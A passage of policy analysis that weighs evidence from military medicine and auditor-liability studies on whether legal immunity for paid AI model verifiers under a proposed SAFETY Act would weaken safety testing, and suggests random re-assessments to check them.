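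This study is the best evidence for immunity, but it applies only partly to AI. Military doctors earn a salary and gain nothing by telling a patient that he is healthy, so they are most like an evaluator that CAISI pays. A verifier hired by the developer has a customer who wants good news. Military doctors also faced no personal liability to any patient, because the United States takes their place as the defendant. The study therefore measured what happened when the institution was immune, while colleagues and superiors could still notice bad work.

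The finding about harm is even harder to apply to AI evaluation. Hospitals treat so many patients that researchers can see whether death rates or readmissions rise. An AI catastrophe may happen once in many years or never, so a decline in the quality of testing could go unnoticed until one occurred. A 5% cut in testing would save a hospital money spent on unnecessary scans, but it might be a serious loss in an evaluation of a dangerous model, where the extra tests may be the most valuable part of the job.

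Auditors are closer to licensed verifiers, because the companies they examine pay them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Among other changes, it generally stopped discovery while a judge considered a motion to dismiss, as section 5(q) would. In *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) studied auditors' last reports on companies that then went bankrupt. After the law passed, those reports were less likely than before to warn that the company might not survive.

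Critics of the immunity should worry about this kind of leniency. But the study compares two periods, and other changes in the late 1990s may have contributed to the difference, including audit firms' growing income from selling consulting to the companies they audited. Verifiers could face a similar conflict of interest unless the Under Secretary's rules prevent it.

Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability*, found no evidence of such a decline in audit quality when British firms became limited liability partnerships. Britain began allowing this around the turn of the century, so partners in firms that switched no longer risked their homes and savings over a colleague's mistake. But the firm itself could still be sued and lose everything it owned. The result supports limiting what a verifier can lose, as the SAFETY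 Act does, much more than it supports removing its liability.

Congress could get better evidence from the verifiers themselves. Section 5(h) would let the Under Secretary order further assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If she ordered them for a random sample of reports from the start, and published how often the two assessments disagreed, she could tell whether immune verifiers were missing more than they should. Checking only after an incident would overlook failures that had not yet hurt anyone.
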